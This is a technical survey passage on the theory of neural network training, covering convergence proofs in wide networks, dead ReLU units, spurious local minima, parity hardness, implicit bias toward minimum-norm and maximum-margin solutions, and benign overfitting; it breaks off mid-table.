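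In the limit of infinite width, if the network starts as the zero function, its final prediction for a new input x is h(x)ᵀH∞⁻¹Y, where h(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input. This is kernel regression, an older method that predicts by similarity to training examples. The designer fixes the measure of similarity before training by choosing the architecture and the distribution of starting weights, so the network does not learn features from the data. Min and colleagues report that networks trained in this kernel regime generalise poorly in practice. Smaller starting weights lead to feature learning, but H then changes during training and the proof no longer applies.

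### Treating the units as a distribution

Width can go to infinity without freezing the features if the output is divided by m instead of √m, so that the network averages its units. To change the output by 1, the units must then move by an amount of order 1, however many there are. In the limit, a probability distribution ρ over the weights w of a single unit replaces the list of weights, and the network computes

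f(x) = ∫ φ(x; w) dρ(w),

where φ(x; w) is the output of a unit with weights w. Theorists call this the mean-field limit.

The loss is convex in the distribution ρ because averaging two distributions pools the units of two networks and averages their outputs, and the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. Averaging the weights can instead give a higher loss than the average of the two losses. For example, suppose two networks each have one unit that computes w₁w₂x, with weights (1, 1) in one network and (−1, −1) in the other. Both networks compute x. Averaging their weights gives (0, 0), which produces the zero function, while a network that averages the outputs of both units still computes x.

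Convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent cannot move freely among distributions. It has to move each unit continuously and cannot delete a unit in one place and create one in another. This motion is a Wasserstein gradient flow, a steepest descent in which the size of a change is measured by how far it moves the units. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that if this flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. Besides some smoothness, the main version of the theorem assumes that scaling up a unit's weights scales its output by a fixed power of the same factor, and that the starting distribution includes units in every direction.

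If a distribution is suboptimal, convexity implies that adding a little mass in some direction would lower the loss. Units are initialized in every direction and the flow preserves this coverage, so some units already point in that direction, and the scaling property lets them grow. The flow therefore cannot settle at a suboptimal distribution.

The theorem assumes convergence and gives neither a rate nor the number of units a finite network needs to follow the limit closely. Tsipory and colleagues note that guarantees for finite mean-field networks remain limited and usually rest on restrictive assumptions. Most results of this kind also cover only two or three layers, as Akiyama (2025) observes in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*.

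### Convergence proofs outside the kernel regime

If the weights travel far, a proof needs another reason why the smallest eigenvalue of H stays bounded away from zero. In linear networks, a conserved quantity can provide that reason. In the two-weight network, gradient flow changes w₁² and w₂² at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. H = w₁² + w₂² is at least as large as that difference, so a start at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5 keeps H at or above 3.75, however far the weights move. Min and colleagues describe a matrix version of this argument. It gives a positive lower bound for almost every random start of a two-layer linear network and extends to certain deeper ones.

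*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers general architectures, including a standard form of transformer. It relies instead on the networks being analytic, which means that a power series describes them near every point. This allows smooth units such as GELU and tanh but excludes ReLU. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. So if one layer near the output has more units than the number of examples times the dimension of each output, the other layers can be narrow and H will still have full rank at almost all weights, possibly after a tiny rescaling of the layers.

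Wang proves that for almost every starting point, full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss until the slope is below a chosen tolerance, provided the step size stays below a limit set by the local curvature. Each step s multiplies the loss by at most 1 − cₛ, where cₛ is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of H at that step. Every cₛ is positive, but this does not guarantee that the loss approaches zero. If the values of cₛ were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the factors 1 − cₛ would multiply to one half, so the bound would never fall below half the starting loss.

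A second theorem in the paper states that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum. At a stationary point Jᵀ(Z − Y) is zero, so if H has full rank, the errors Z − Y must be zero. Every bad stationary point therefore lies inside the excluded set. The set's zero volume is only weak evidence that training avoids bad stationary points, because the stationary points of any non-constant analytic loss have zero volume anyway, and a bad local minimum can be a single point that attracts training from a large region of starting points. Wang describes the theorem as a statement about the loss landscape rather than a guarantee about optimisation, and notes that training may approach a bad point in the excluded set from outside the set.

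Training may also have no finite end point. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, prove for many smooth activation functions that gradient flow either converges to a stationary point or carries the weights to infinity while the loss settles at a limiting value. Suppose the target is x² and the units compute softplus, σ(u) = log(1 + eᵘ). The expression

4[σ(εx) + σ(−εx) − 2σ(0)] / ε²

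approaches x² as ε shrinks, but it never equals x² exactly, and its output weights grow as 4/ε². At ε = 0.1 they are already 400. For any polynomial target of degree two or more, and a large enough network and data set, Kranz and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. Strictly speaking, such a problem has no global minimum.

They also prove that any gradient flow converges to the lowest possible loss once its loss falls below a certain threshold above that value. The theorem does not guarantee that a random start gets below the threshold. The proofs cover gradient flow but not SGD. The divergence disappears with ReLU units or with a penalty on the squared weights. In experiments with SGD and other optimisers, including one on handwritten digits, the weights grew as the loss fell.

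Akiyama proves that block coordinate descent, a different training method, converges to arbitrarily small loss at any depth. The method treats each layer's outputs as free variables and penalises any mismatch with what the layer actually computes. Starting from the last layer, it adjusts these variables to fit the labels, then adjusts the layer below to produce them, and so on down to the input. Each layer's target can be traced backwards because the activation function is strictly increasing. The first layer must then match arbitrary targets on all examples, which the theorem ensures by requiring linearly independent inputs and no more examples than input dimensions. Even a linear model can fit every label on such data. CIFAR-10 does not meet these requirements because it has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each.

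Tsipory and colleagues include noise in their proof. They study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, together with a weight decay matched to the starting distribution. A larger value of the parameter β means less noise. In the long run, the weights follow the starting distribution multiplied by e^(−βL), up to a constant. A counterpart of the second law of thermodynamics guarantees that the distribution of the weights never moves further from this long-run form. Because this form is tied to the starting distribution, an event that is extremely unlikely at the start stays unlikely at all later times.

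The proof bounds the probability that H has a small eigenvalue. In a wide network, this probability is exponentially small in the width at the start of training. At later times the bound weakens to roughly p^(1/β), where p is the starting probability. For p = e^(−1000) and β = 100, the bound is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Individual weights can move far from their starting values, as long as their distribution stays close to the initial one.

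The expected loss then falls exponentially to a positive floor, because the noise never stops. With standard scaling, the floor is of order n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deeper networks. A low floor requires a large β, which requires a wider network. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width must be of order n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deeper networks. Both widths exceed what earlier proofs require. Tsipory and colleagues prove that the loss can reach zero with high probability if the noise stops after a set time, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

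The theorem does not cover ordinary SGD, whose noise comes from the choice of examples and varies with direction and position. It also does not rule out that the network stays in the kernel regime. But in an experiment with one hidden layer, J turned substantially away from its starting direction under noisy training, which suggests that the network left that regime. The proofs are long and new, so the result is better read as a promising way to control H without confining the weights than as an explanation of why practical training works.

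Tsipory and colleagues also argue that no such theorem can hold for arbitrary labels if β grows more slowly than n. At those noise levels, an earlier bound forces the error on new data close to the training error as n grows. Low training loss would then imply accurate predictions of new random labels, which is impossible.

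## When training stops above the lowest loss

Convergence proofs for wide networks show that the slope stays steep until the loss is close to zero. In other networks, the slope can vanish or become too weak to guide training even though weights with much lower loss exist.

### A unit that never switches on

Take a network with a single ReLU unit, f(x) = v·max(0, wx + b), and the training examples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The weights v = 1, w = 1, b = 0 fit them exactly. Suppose training starts at v = 1, w = 1, b = −3 instead. The unit's input wx + b is then −3, −2 and −1 on the three examples, so the network outputs zero on all of them and the average squared error is 5/3. On each example the slopes are

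- for w: 2(f − y)·v·s·x
- for b: 2(f − y)·v·s
- for v: 2(f − y)·max(0, wx + b)

where s is 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 if it is negative. Every slope is zero, so gradient descent never moves, although changing b to −1 would cut the loss to 2/3. Practitioners call this a dead ReLU. At wx + b = 0, where the ReLU has a corner, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning*, note that the software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use the slope from the left, which is also zero.

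Other optimisers do not help a unit that starts out dead. Momentum methods and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, compute their steps from present and past slopes, which are all zero for this unit. Weight decay does not help either, because it shrinks w and b by the same fraction and so leaves the sign of wx + b unchanged. A dead unit in the first layer stays dead because its inputs are the data, which do not change. A dead unit in a later layer may recover, because its inputs change as the earlier layers train.

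Dead units are common at the start of training when each unit has few inputs. If w and b come from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and x ranges from 0 to 1, the unit is dead when b and w + b are both negative, which happens with probability 3/8. In a first layer of 50 such units, the chance that fewer than three are dead is about 3 in 100 million.

### Networks too small for their data

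*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) uses dead units to prove a general theorem. It considers a sequence of fully connected ReLU networks with more and more weights, trained with squared error from random normal starting weights on distinct inputs. The key condition is that, with probability tending to one along the sequence, the lowest loss each network could reach is above zero. The probability that training ever reaches that lowest loss then tends to zero. The result covers SGD, Adam and seven related optimisers, with any batch sizes and any step sizes, even negative ones.

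The proof depends on the dead units alone, which is why the step sizes do not matter. In a wide first layer, at least three units are very likely to be dead at the start, and they stay dead. A network with three dead units has a strictly higher lowest loss than the same network with all units available, as long as some error remains. With one input, for example, three spare units can form

max(0, x − c + ε) − 2·max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − ε),

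a triangular bump of height ε at x = c that is zero further than ε from c. If the network is wrong by r on the training example at c, a bump scaled to height r and narrow enough to miss the other examples removes that error and changes nothing else in the training data. Training cannot build the bump because its three units never receive a correction.

The condition that the lowest loss stays above zero requires the data to outgrow the network, because a growing network would soon fit any fixed training set exactly, as Zhang and colleagues' construction shows. The guarantees for wide networks instead assume that the data stay fixed while the width grows until a perfect fit exists. Such networks also contain dead units, but if 3,750 of 10,000 units are dead, the other 6,250 can still fit a small training set. Jentzen and Riekert (2024) proved an earlier version of the result for networks with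 one hidden layer in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*. They explicitly exclude the overparameterised case and cite the proofs that training succeeds there.

How much the theorem matters for real networks depends on how many dead units they have. Do and colleagues count a first-layer unit as dead only if it is off everywhere in the cube of possible inputs. For a colour image with 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and all weights and offsets drawn from one normal distribution, each unit has a chance below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ of being dead. A unit is more likely to be off on all the images that actually occur, but this proof applies to image data only at widths far beyond those of any real network.

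Do and colleagues also note that their theorem does not show that training fails. The loss may settle slightly above its lowest possible value, and they argue that this must be what happens if training succeeds in this setting. Jentzen and Riekert cite proofs of such near-optimal convergence, but only for simplified cases, such as networks with one input in which only the offsets are trained. A slightly higher loss does not necessarily mean a worse function, since on some tasks the solution with the lowest loss is not the good one.

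Dead units do more damage when they fill a whole layer. No signal then passes through, so the network computes a constant, and training can change only that constant. In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) prove that every fully connected network with ReLU or similar units has a positive probability of missing the lowest expected error over the data distribution. For networks of limited width, this probability tends to one as the depth grows. A ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, so a later unit with only negative weights and a negative offset is always off. In a layer of two units that receives two inputs, all six weights and offsets are negative with probability 1/64. Among 100 such layers, the chance that at least one is dead is at least 79 per cent. This is a good reason to avoid very deep,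 very narrow networks, but we can infer little from it about wide ones.

### Local minima in small networks

Training can also get stuck when every unit is active and a perfect solution exists. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) generated the correct outputs with a target network of k ReLU units with perpendicular weight vectors of length one. They then trained a second network of the same form to match it, with all output weights fixed at 1. The loss was the expected squared error over Gaussian inputs, so a limited sample could not have caused training to get stuck.

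The experiments ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes up to 20 units. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended close to a spurious local minimum, meaning one that is not global.

| Units in the target | Same number in the trained network | One extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 58.5 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 80.3 | 10.1 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 49.1 |

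With equal sizes, the share rose from 0.3 per cent at six units to 94 per cent at 20. With two or more extra units, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima, but they trained networks of at most 20 units and caution that larger ones may have some.

Training that slows near a saddle can look as if it has reached a local minimum, so they checked the end points by computer-assisted proof. At each one, they used exact arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the slope and a lower bound on the smallest curvature. If the slope is tiny and the curvature is clearly positive in every direction, there must be a true local minimum nearby. In these cases, it was within two millionths of the end point.

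The smallest example has six units. Five of them nearly match five of the target units, but each also has a small component, about 0.31, in the direction of the sixth target. The remaining unit points partly away from the sixth target, with a component of −0.60. Together, the five small components substitute for a unit that matches the sixth target, and any small move of the remaining unit towards that target raises the loss.

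Runs in this experiment often failed to reach the global minimum, but the stuck runs still removed roughly 98 to 99 per cent of the error left by the best constant prediction. With six target units, they ended at a loss of about 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for the constant prediction. With 20 target units, they ended at about 0.033, compared with 3.41.

Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, explain why a few extra units help so much. They prove that adding units can turn families of spurious minima in the same problem into saddles. One family, with the same symmetry as the six-unit example, exists for six or more target units when there are no extra units, and for eight or more when there is one. It disappears with two extra units. Six and eight are also the smallest sizes at which Safran and Shamir found spurious minima with zero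 and one extra unit. The extra units hardly change the loss at these points, but they add directions in which it decreases.

In the most symmetric family of minima, one extra unit is enough to turn a minimum into a saddle. For large networks, though, the new downward curvature is only about −0.0075, so training takes a long time to leave the saddle. Less symmetric families need more extra units. Arjevani and Field's analysis covers networks of finite size, unlike the wide-network proofs, but only for particular families of minima in one highly symmetric problem.

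### Targets that leave almost no trace in the gradient

In the 1992 hardness result that Kawaguchi cites, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights let a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit classify a given set of examples correctly. An efficient method for all such cases would also solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show how hard typical data are. It also concerns a tiny network of fixed size, and the question becomes trivial with enough extra units because a perfect fit then always exists.

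Gradient descent can fail to learn parity functions. In this task, the label is +1 if a hidden subset of the d input bits contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network on these labels with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is wide enough to represent every parity. At around d = 30, the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

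A short calculation shows why. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the label and ½(p − h)² the error. The gradient of the expected loss is

E[p∇p] − E[h∇p],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the secret subset. For a single weight, let g(x) be the derivative of p with respect to it, so that the second term is E[hg], the correlation between g and the parity. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and each has an average square of 1. The 2ᵈ parities therefore act like perpendicular axes, and by Pythagoras' theorem

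sum of E[hg]² over all parities h = E[g²].

One function g cannot correlate strongly with many parities. For a randomly chosen parity h, the expected value of E[hg]² is E[g²]/2ᵈ. Summing over all weights gives an average squared length of at most G²/2ᵈ for the part of the gradient that depends on the target, where G² is the average squared length of ∇p.

With d = 30, the informative part of the gradient has a typical length of at most G/32,768. If the gradient comes from a batch of B random examples, its sampling noise is of order G/√B, so B would have to be about a billion for the informative part to stand out from the noise. The bound holds at any fixed setting of the weights and for any architecture, so a larger network does not help unless it makes G enormous. The difficulty arises because the loss surface, and therefore its slope, is almost the same whichever subset is the right one,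 not because of local minima.

The data still contain enough information to identify the subset. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 for which bits belong to it, so a few dozen examples and Gaussian elimination usually recover it. A single example's gradient, (p − h)∇p, also reveals its label, as long as ∇p is not zero. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could therefore reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual inputs, so a small average signal does not prove that SGD fails. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that SGD could learn random parities in polynomial time from carefully designed starting weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formal impossibility result covers a model of training, rather than ordinary SGD, in which the method receives the gradient of the expected loss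 with a tiny arbitrary error.

The difficulty also depends on the subset being chosen at random. If the designer knows in advance that the label is the parity of all the bits, a suitable recurrent network can learn it. Other families of functions are hard too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a similar bound for rapidly oscillating functions of a weighted sum of the inputs, and *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the approach to families whose members are only approximately pairwise independent.

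### Targets that training can learn in stages

Intermediate signals can make such problems easy. In another of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiments, each input was a set of k small pictures of a line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped in one direction. A network trained only on this label learned more slowly as k grew, and for large enough k it made no progress within 20,000 steps. A network also trained on the slope of each line needed at most 2,500 steps.

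Some targets supply intermediate signals by themselves. Let the inputs be d independent random values of +1 or −1, and let the target be

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

While the network's output is still close to zero, the correction to a unit's weight wⱼ is proportional to E[y xⱼ σ′(w·x)], where σ′ is the slope of the unit's smooth activation function. When the weights are tiny, σ′ is almost constant, so the correction is proportional to E[y xⱼ], which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for every other input. Once w₁ has grown, σ′ varies with x₁, and the correction to w₂ includes a term proportional to E[y x₁x₂], which is also 1. Once the unit depends on both x₁ and x₂, the correction to w₃ gains a similar term.

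The target x₁x₂x₃ alone has no such first step. The correction to w₁ is initially proportional to w₂w₃, which is of order 1/d if the starting weights are of order 1/√d. Theorists measure this difference by the target's leap, which is the largest number of new inputs that any term introduces when the terms are taken in the most favourable order. The leap is 1 for the sum, 3 for the product alone and 15 for a parity of 15 bits. The expected training time grows as a power of d that increases with the leap, though the supporting proofs are for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions.

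In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a related measure for transformers, the architecture behind large language models, called the globality degree. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give usable information about the answer. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if this degree stays constant as the input grows. They use the term "globality barrier" for the failure they predict when the degree does not stay constant.

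The test case is a list of links that form either one closed loop of 2n points or two separate loops of n points each. The network must decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look statistically the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task at n = 7 and above within 100,000 steps of 512 fresh examples each. For models with 25 and 85 million weights, the amount of training needed also rose steeply with n. Suitable weights exist if the depth grows with the logarithm of the input size, so a lack of expressive power does not explain these results.

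Abbe and colleagues prove the barrier for a variant with three loops, under technical assumptions on the training, but the general statement remains a conjecture. Extra space for intermediate text does not remove the barrier if training gives no guidance on what to write there. Training on correct intermediate steps can remove it, because each step then depends on only a few earlier tokens. Transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits also handled 50 to 55 bits when they used a format in which each step builds only on the previous state. These results apply to transformers trained from scratch on one task, whereas a pretrained language model has already been trained on many worked solutions.

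### Language models do not fit their data exactly

Language-model pretraining lowers the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. This loss is zero only if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1. A model with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each has 160 billion bits of weights. If it were trained on 10 trillion tokens and fitted them exactly, its weights would be a compressed copy of the text, at 0.016 bits per token. Ordinary text is far too unpredictable to compress that much, so the model can't reach zero loss. This is consistent with Wilson's 2025 observation that many large language models are not overparameterised.

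Theorems about interpolating solutions, including guarantees that wide networks reach zero loss and results about which perfect fit training selects, therefore do not directly apply to pretraining. The condition in Do and colleagues' theorem, that the lowest loss is above zero, describes pretraining better, but the theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with squared error, not transformers with a logarithmic loss. Pretraining runs commonly end after about one pass through most of the text, while the loss is still falling, and nobody knows the lowest loss that a given large model could reach on its data. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, can come much closer to an exact fit, because the model has billions of weights and only a few thousand examples to fit.

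## Smallest norm and largest margin among perfect fits

If gradient descent on a linear model reaches zero loss, it ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting weights. This follows from the geometry of the gradient steps, and theorists use a related argument to identify the classifier that training approaches on separable data. For nonlinear networks, they have only weaker versions of these results.

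### The nearest perfect fit

Take a linear model with two weights and one training example, which has inputs 1 and 2 and desired output 5. The perfect fits are all pairs with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. They form a line through (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). The squared error has the gradient

2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2),

so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0), this path meets the line at (1, 2), and from (3, 0) it meets the line at (3.4, 0.8). The path is perpendicular to the line of perfect fits, so training ends at the point on the line closest to the start. For a start at the origin, that is the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm is 2.24 at (1, 2), 2.5 at (0, 2.5) and 5 at (5, 0).

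The combination 2w₁ − w₂ stays at 0 throughout the first run and at 6 throughout the second, because the training example contains no information about it.

The general proof is short. Let X be the matrix with one row of inputs per training example, let y be the list of desired outputs, and let w₀ be the starting weights. The gradient of the squared error is a multiple of Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the rows of X. If training ends at a perfect fit w∞, the total displacement w∞ − w₀ is therefore also a weighted sum of rows. Any other perfect fit v satisfies Xv = Xw∞, so v − w∞ is perpendicular to every row and hence to the displacement. By Pythagoras' theorem,

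‖v − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖v − w∞‖²,

and v lies further from the start than w∞ does.

Sutherland (2023) also proves, in the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization*, that training reaches w∞ if the steps are small enough. In the two-weight example, the step size must be below 0.2. SGD on small batches ends at the same point if it reaches zero loss, because each example's gradient is a multiple of that example's row. Noise in any other direction would stay in the weights, since no later gradient could remove it. Adam's steps need not be weighted sums of rows, so Adam can end at a different perfect fit.

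### The widest margin

In classification with labels +1 and −1, a linear model predicts the sign of w·x, and the logistic loss for an example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The data are separable if some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every y w·x and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize the loss, and the weights grow without bound during training. The predictions depend only on the direction of w, because its length does not affect the sign of w·x.

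Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, determined this direction. For any separable data, any starting weights and small enough steps, they proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y w·x ≥ 1 on every example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The vector ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The support vector machine, an older method, computes the same separator on purpose.

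The examples nearest the boundary determine the direction because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−y w·x). Suppose two inputs of equal length lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. The nearer one contributes 148 times as much as the other when the weights have length 5, and about 22,000 times as much when they have length 10. Eventually only the nearest examples, called support vectors, move the weights noticeably, so the direction of w becomes a positive combination of them. This is the first-order condition for the largest margin, and because the problem is convex, it guarantees a global optimum.

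Training approaches that optimum very slowly, as a solvable case shows. The case has two examples labelled +1, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 3), and uses the exponential loss exp(−w₁) + exp(−3w₂), which behaves like the logistic loss once the weights are large. Gradient flow from the origin gives w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ⅓ log(1 + 9t). The maximum-margin direction has w₂/w₁ = 1/3. In the table, the margin is the smaller of w₁ and 3w₂, divided by the length of w.

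| Time t | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.847 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.439 | 0.916 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000011 | 0.386 | 0.933 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.333 | 0.949 |

At the start, w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁ because the second example has the larger input. By t = 10 it grows only 0.36 times as fast, already close to the final ratio. But the weights are the sum of all past steps, and the early steps remain a noticeable share of that sum because it grows only as log t. The error in the ratio of the weights is about 0.73/log t, so it only halves between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, while the loss falls roughly a thousandfold.

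Soudry and colleagues argue that this helps explain why a classifier can keep improving with training long after it makes no errors on the training data. The loss on new data may rise at the same time, because larger weights increase the loss on every new example the classifier gets wrong. Variable step sizes can speed up convergence. In the example above, dividing each step by the current loss makes log t grow in proportion to the number of steps. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) studies such schedules, and its experiments suggest that the speedup may extend to nonlinear networks.

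Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that the best weights under weight decay also tend to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. They also point out that if the classifier has an offset b, trained as a weight on a constant input, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b² under the margin constraints. The standard support vector machine minimises only ‖w‖², so its boundary can differ.

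### Stationary margins in deep networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without offsets have this property, and the power equals the number of layers. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019), by Lyu and Li, extends the margin result to such networks. Once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin, normalised for the size of the weights, never decreases. The direction of the weights θ tends to a stationary point of the problem

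minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i,

where f(θ; x) is the network's output.

This theorem is weaker than the title suggests. A stationary point here satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the counterpart of a zero slope for problems with constraints. For a linear classifier, these conditions guarantee the largest margin. But a deep network's constraints are not convex, so a stationary point may not even be a local minimum, as with the narrow-necked soap film.

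Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that this does happen, even in fully connected ReLU networks with two layers. For example, suppose a network has two ReLU units without offsets and is trained on two examples labelled +1, with inputs (3, 1) and (−3, 1). The first unit starts with a positive output weight and is on for both examples, while the second is off for both and so never changes. The first unit's input weights turn towards (0, 1) and grow without bound, so the second unit's share of the total weight shrinks to zero.

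With one unit, an output of 1 on both examples requires ½‖θ‖² = 1, while two units that each respond to one example need only 0.63. The single-unit solution is not even a local optimum, but gradient flow never makes the change that would improve it. If the second unit receives tiny weights that switch it on for the first example, the first unit's weights can change direction and shrink, which lowers ½‖θ‖² by more than the second unit adds.

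The table gives Vardi and colleagues' results for two-layer networks. Each entry is the strongest guarantee for the direction that gradient flow approaches.

| Two-layer network | Linear units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Global optimum | None |
| No shared weights, some connections possibly missing | None | None |
| The same, if no hidden unit's weights vanish in the limit | Global optimum | None |
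| The same, if every hidden unit has a non-zero input on every example | Global optimum | Local optimum |
| Shared weights, with non-zero inputs to every hidden unit | None | None |

Training reaches the global optimum in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In deeper networks with missing connections, the guarantee no longer holds even for linear units. Most of the counterexamples use specially chosen starting weights, so they do not show how often training misses the largest margin. For the fully connected ReLU network, Vardi and colleagues prove that training from a random start fails with positive probability.

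### How close ReLU regression comes to the smallest norm

The minimum-norm theorem also fails for regression with ReLU units, because a training example doesn't change the weights of a unit that outputs zero on it. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026), Lai, Wang and colleagues measure the resulting error in networks of one or two units. They place their result between two earlier ones. If all inputs are exactly perpendicular, gradient flow from small weights reaches the minimum-norm fit. For worst-case data, no general rule describes which perfect fit a single unit reaches, but that fit is at most twice as far from the starting weights as the nearest perfect fit.

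Lai and colleagues study random inputs in so many dimensions that they are nearly perpendicular. If the inputs vary equally in all d directions, d must exceed a large multiple of n², where n is the number of examples. A single unit with its output weight fixed at +1 can match positive labels, but the closest it can get to a negative label is zero. Training starts from small weights with the unit on for every example. The first step moves the weights towards the inputs with positive labels and away from those with negative labels, which permanently switches the unit off for the negative examples. From then on, training is ordinary linear regression on the positive examples.

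The first step moves the weights away from the negative examples, and this component remains in the trained solution, while the minimum-norm solution has almost none of it. The distance between the two solutions is of order √(n/d) for labels of order one. The same holds for two units with opposite output signs. With one unit and only positive labels, the two solutions coincide.

Lai and colleagues describe the solutions as very close but not identical. The absolute distance between them is small, but so is the minimum-norm solution, whose length is of order √(n/d) because small weights are enough to fit n nearly perpendicular inputs of length √d. With fixed shares of positive and negative labels, the gap therefore remains a roughly constant fraction of the solution's length however large d becomes. The result also depends on the special starting weights. If training starts from random weights,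 a unit can be off for an example with a positive label and stay off, and training then ends in a local minimum.

### When fitting noise is harmless

Noisy labels are a hard test of whether the minimum-norm fit predicts well, because a perfect fit reproduces the noise on every training example. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it nevertheless predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. Their answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along perpendicular directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions remain after the first k:

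r_k = (Σ λᵢ) / λₖ₊₁ and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

with all sums over i > k. Both equal the number of remaining directions if these have equal variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) relates them to standard measures of effective dimension.

Let k now be the smallest number for which r_k exceeds a certain constant multiple of n. For noise of variance σ², the noise adds an error of order

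σ² (k/n + n/R_k).

This is small if few directions have high variance and far more than n directions have low variance. The total variance must also be small compared with nλ₁, or the fit will miss much of the true pattern.

With 100 examples whose inputs have variance 1 in five directions and variance 1/D in each of D others, k = 5 and R_k = D. The bracket is then 0.05 + 100/D, which is 0.06 for D = 10,000 and 0.30 for D = 400. The low-variance components of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the model can use them to fit each example's noise separately. A new example has different low-variance components, so the weights that fitted the noise hardly affect its prediction. In the five directions that matter for prediction, the minimum-norm fit is therefore almost the same as a fit with weight decay (an explicit penalty on the squared weights), even though its training error is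 zero.

Fitting noise is thus harmless only for some data. Bartlett and colleagues find that the range of variance patterns that make it harmless is much narrower in infinite dimensions than when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers their criteria for the Euclidean norm. For other norms, such as the sum of the absolute values of the weights, it shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can differ in whether fitting the noise is harmless.

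### When the best perfect fit is still bad

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the minimum-norm fit predicts poorly. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, give an exact formula for large problems. Let δ be the number of examples per weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose the true weights are random and Gaussian, and scaled so that the true pattern contributes a variance of 1 to the labels. The average squared error on new data is then

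σ²/(1 − δ) + (1 − δ).

The first term comes from the noise, and no perfect fit can make it smaller. The second comes from the part of the true pattern that the fit misses, because the examples determine the weights in only a fraction δ of directions. With σ = 0.3, the errors are as follows.

| Examples per weight | Noise | Missed pattern | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
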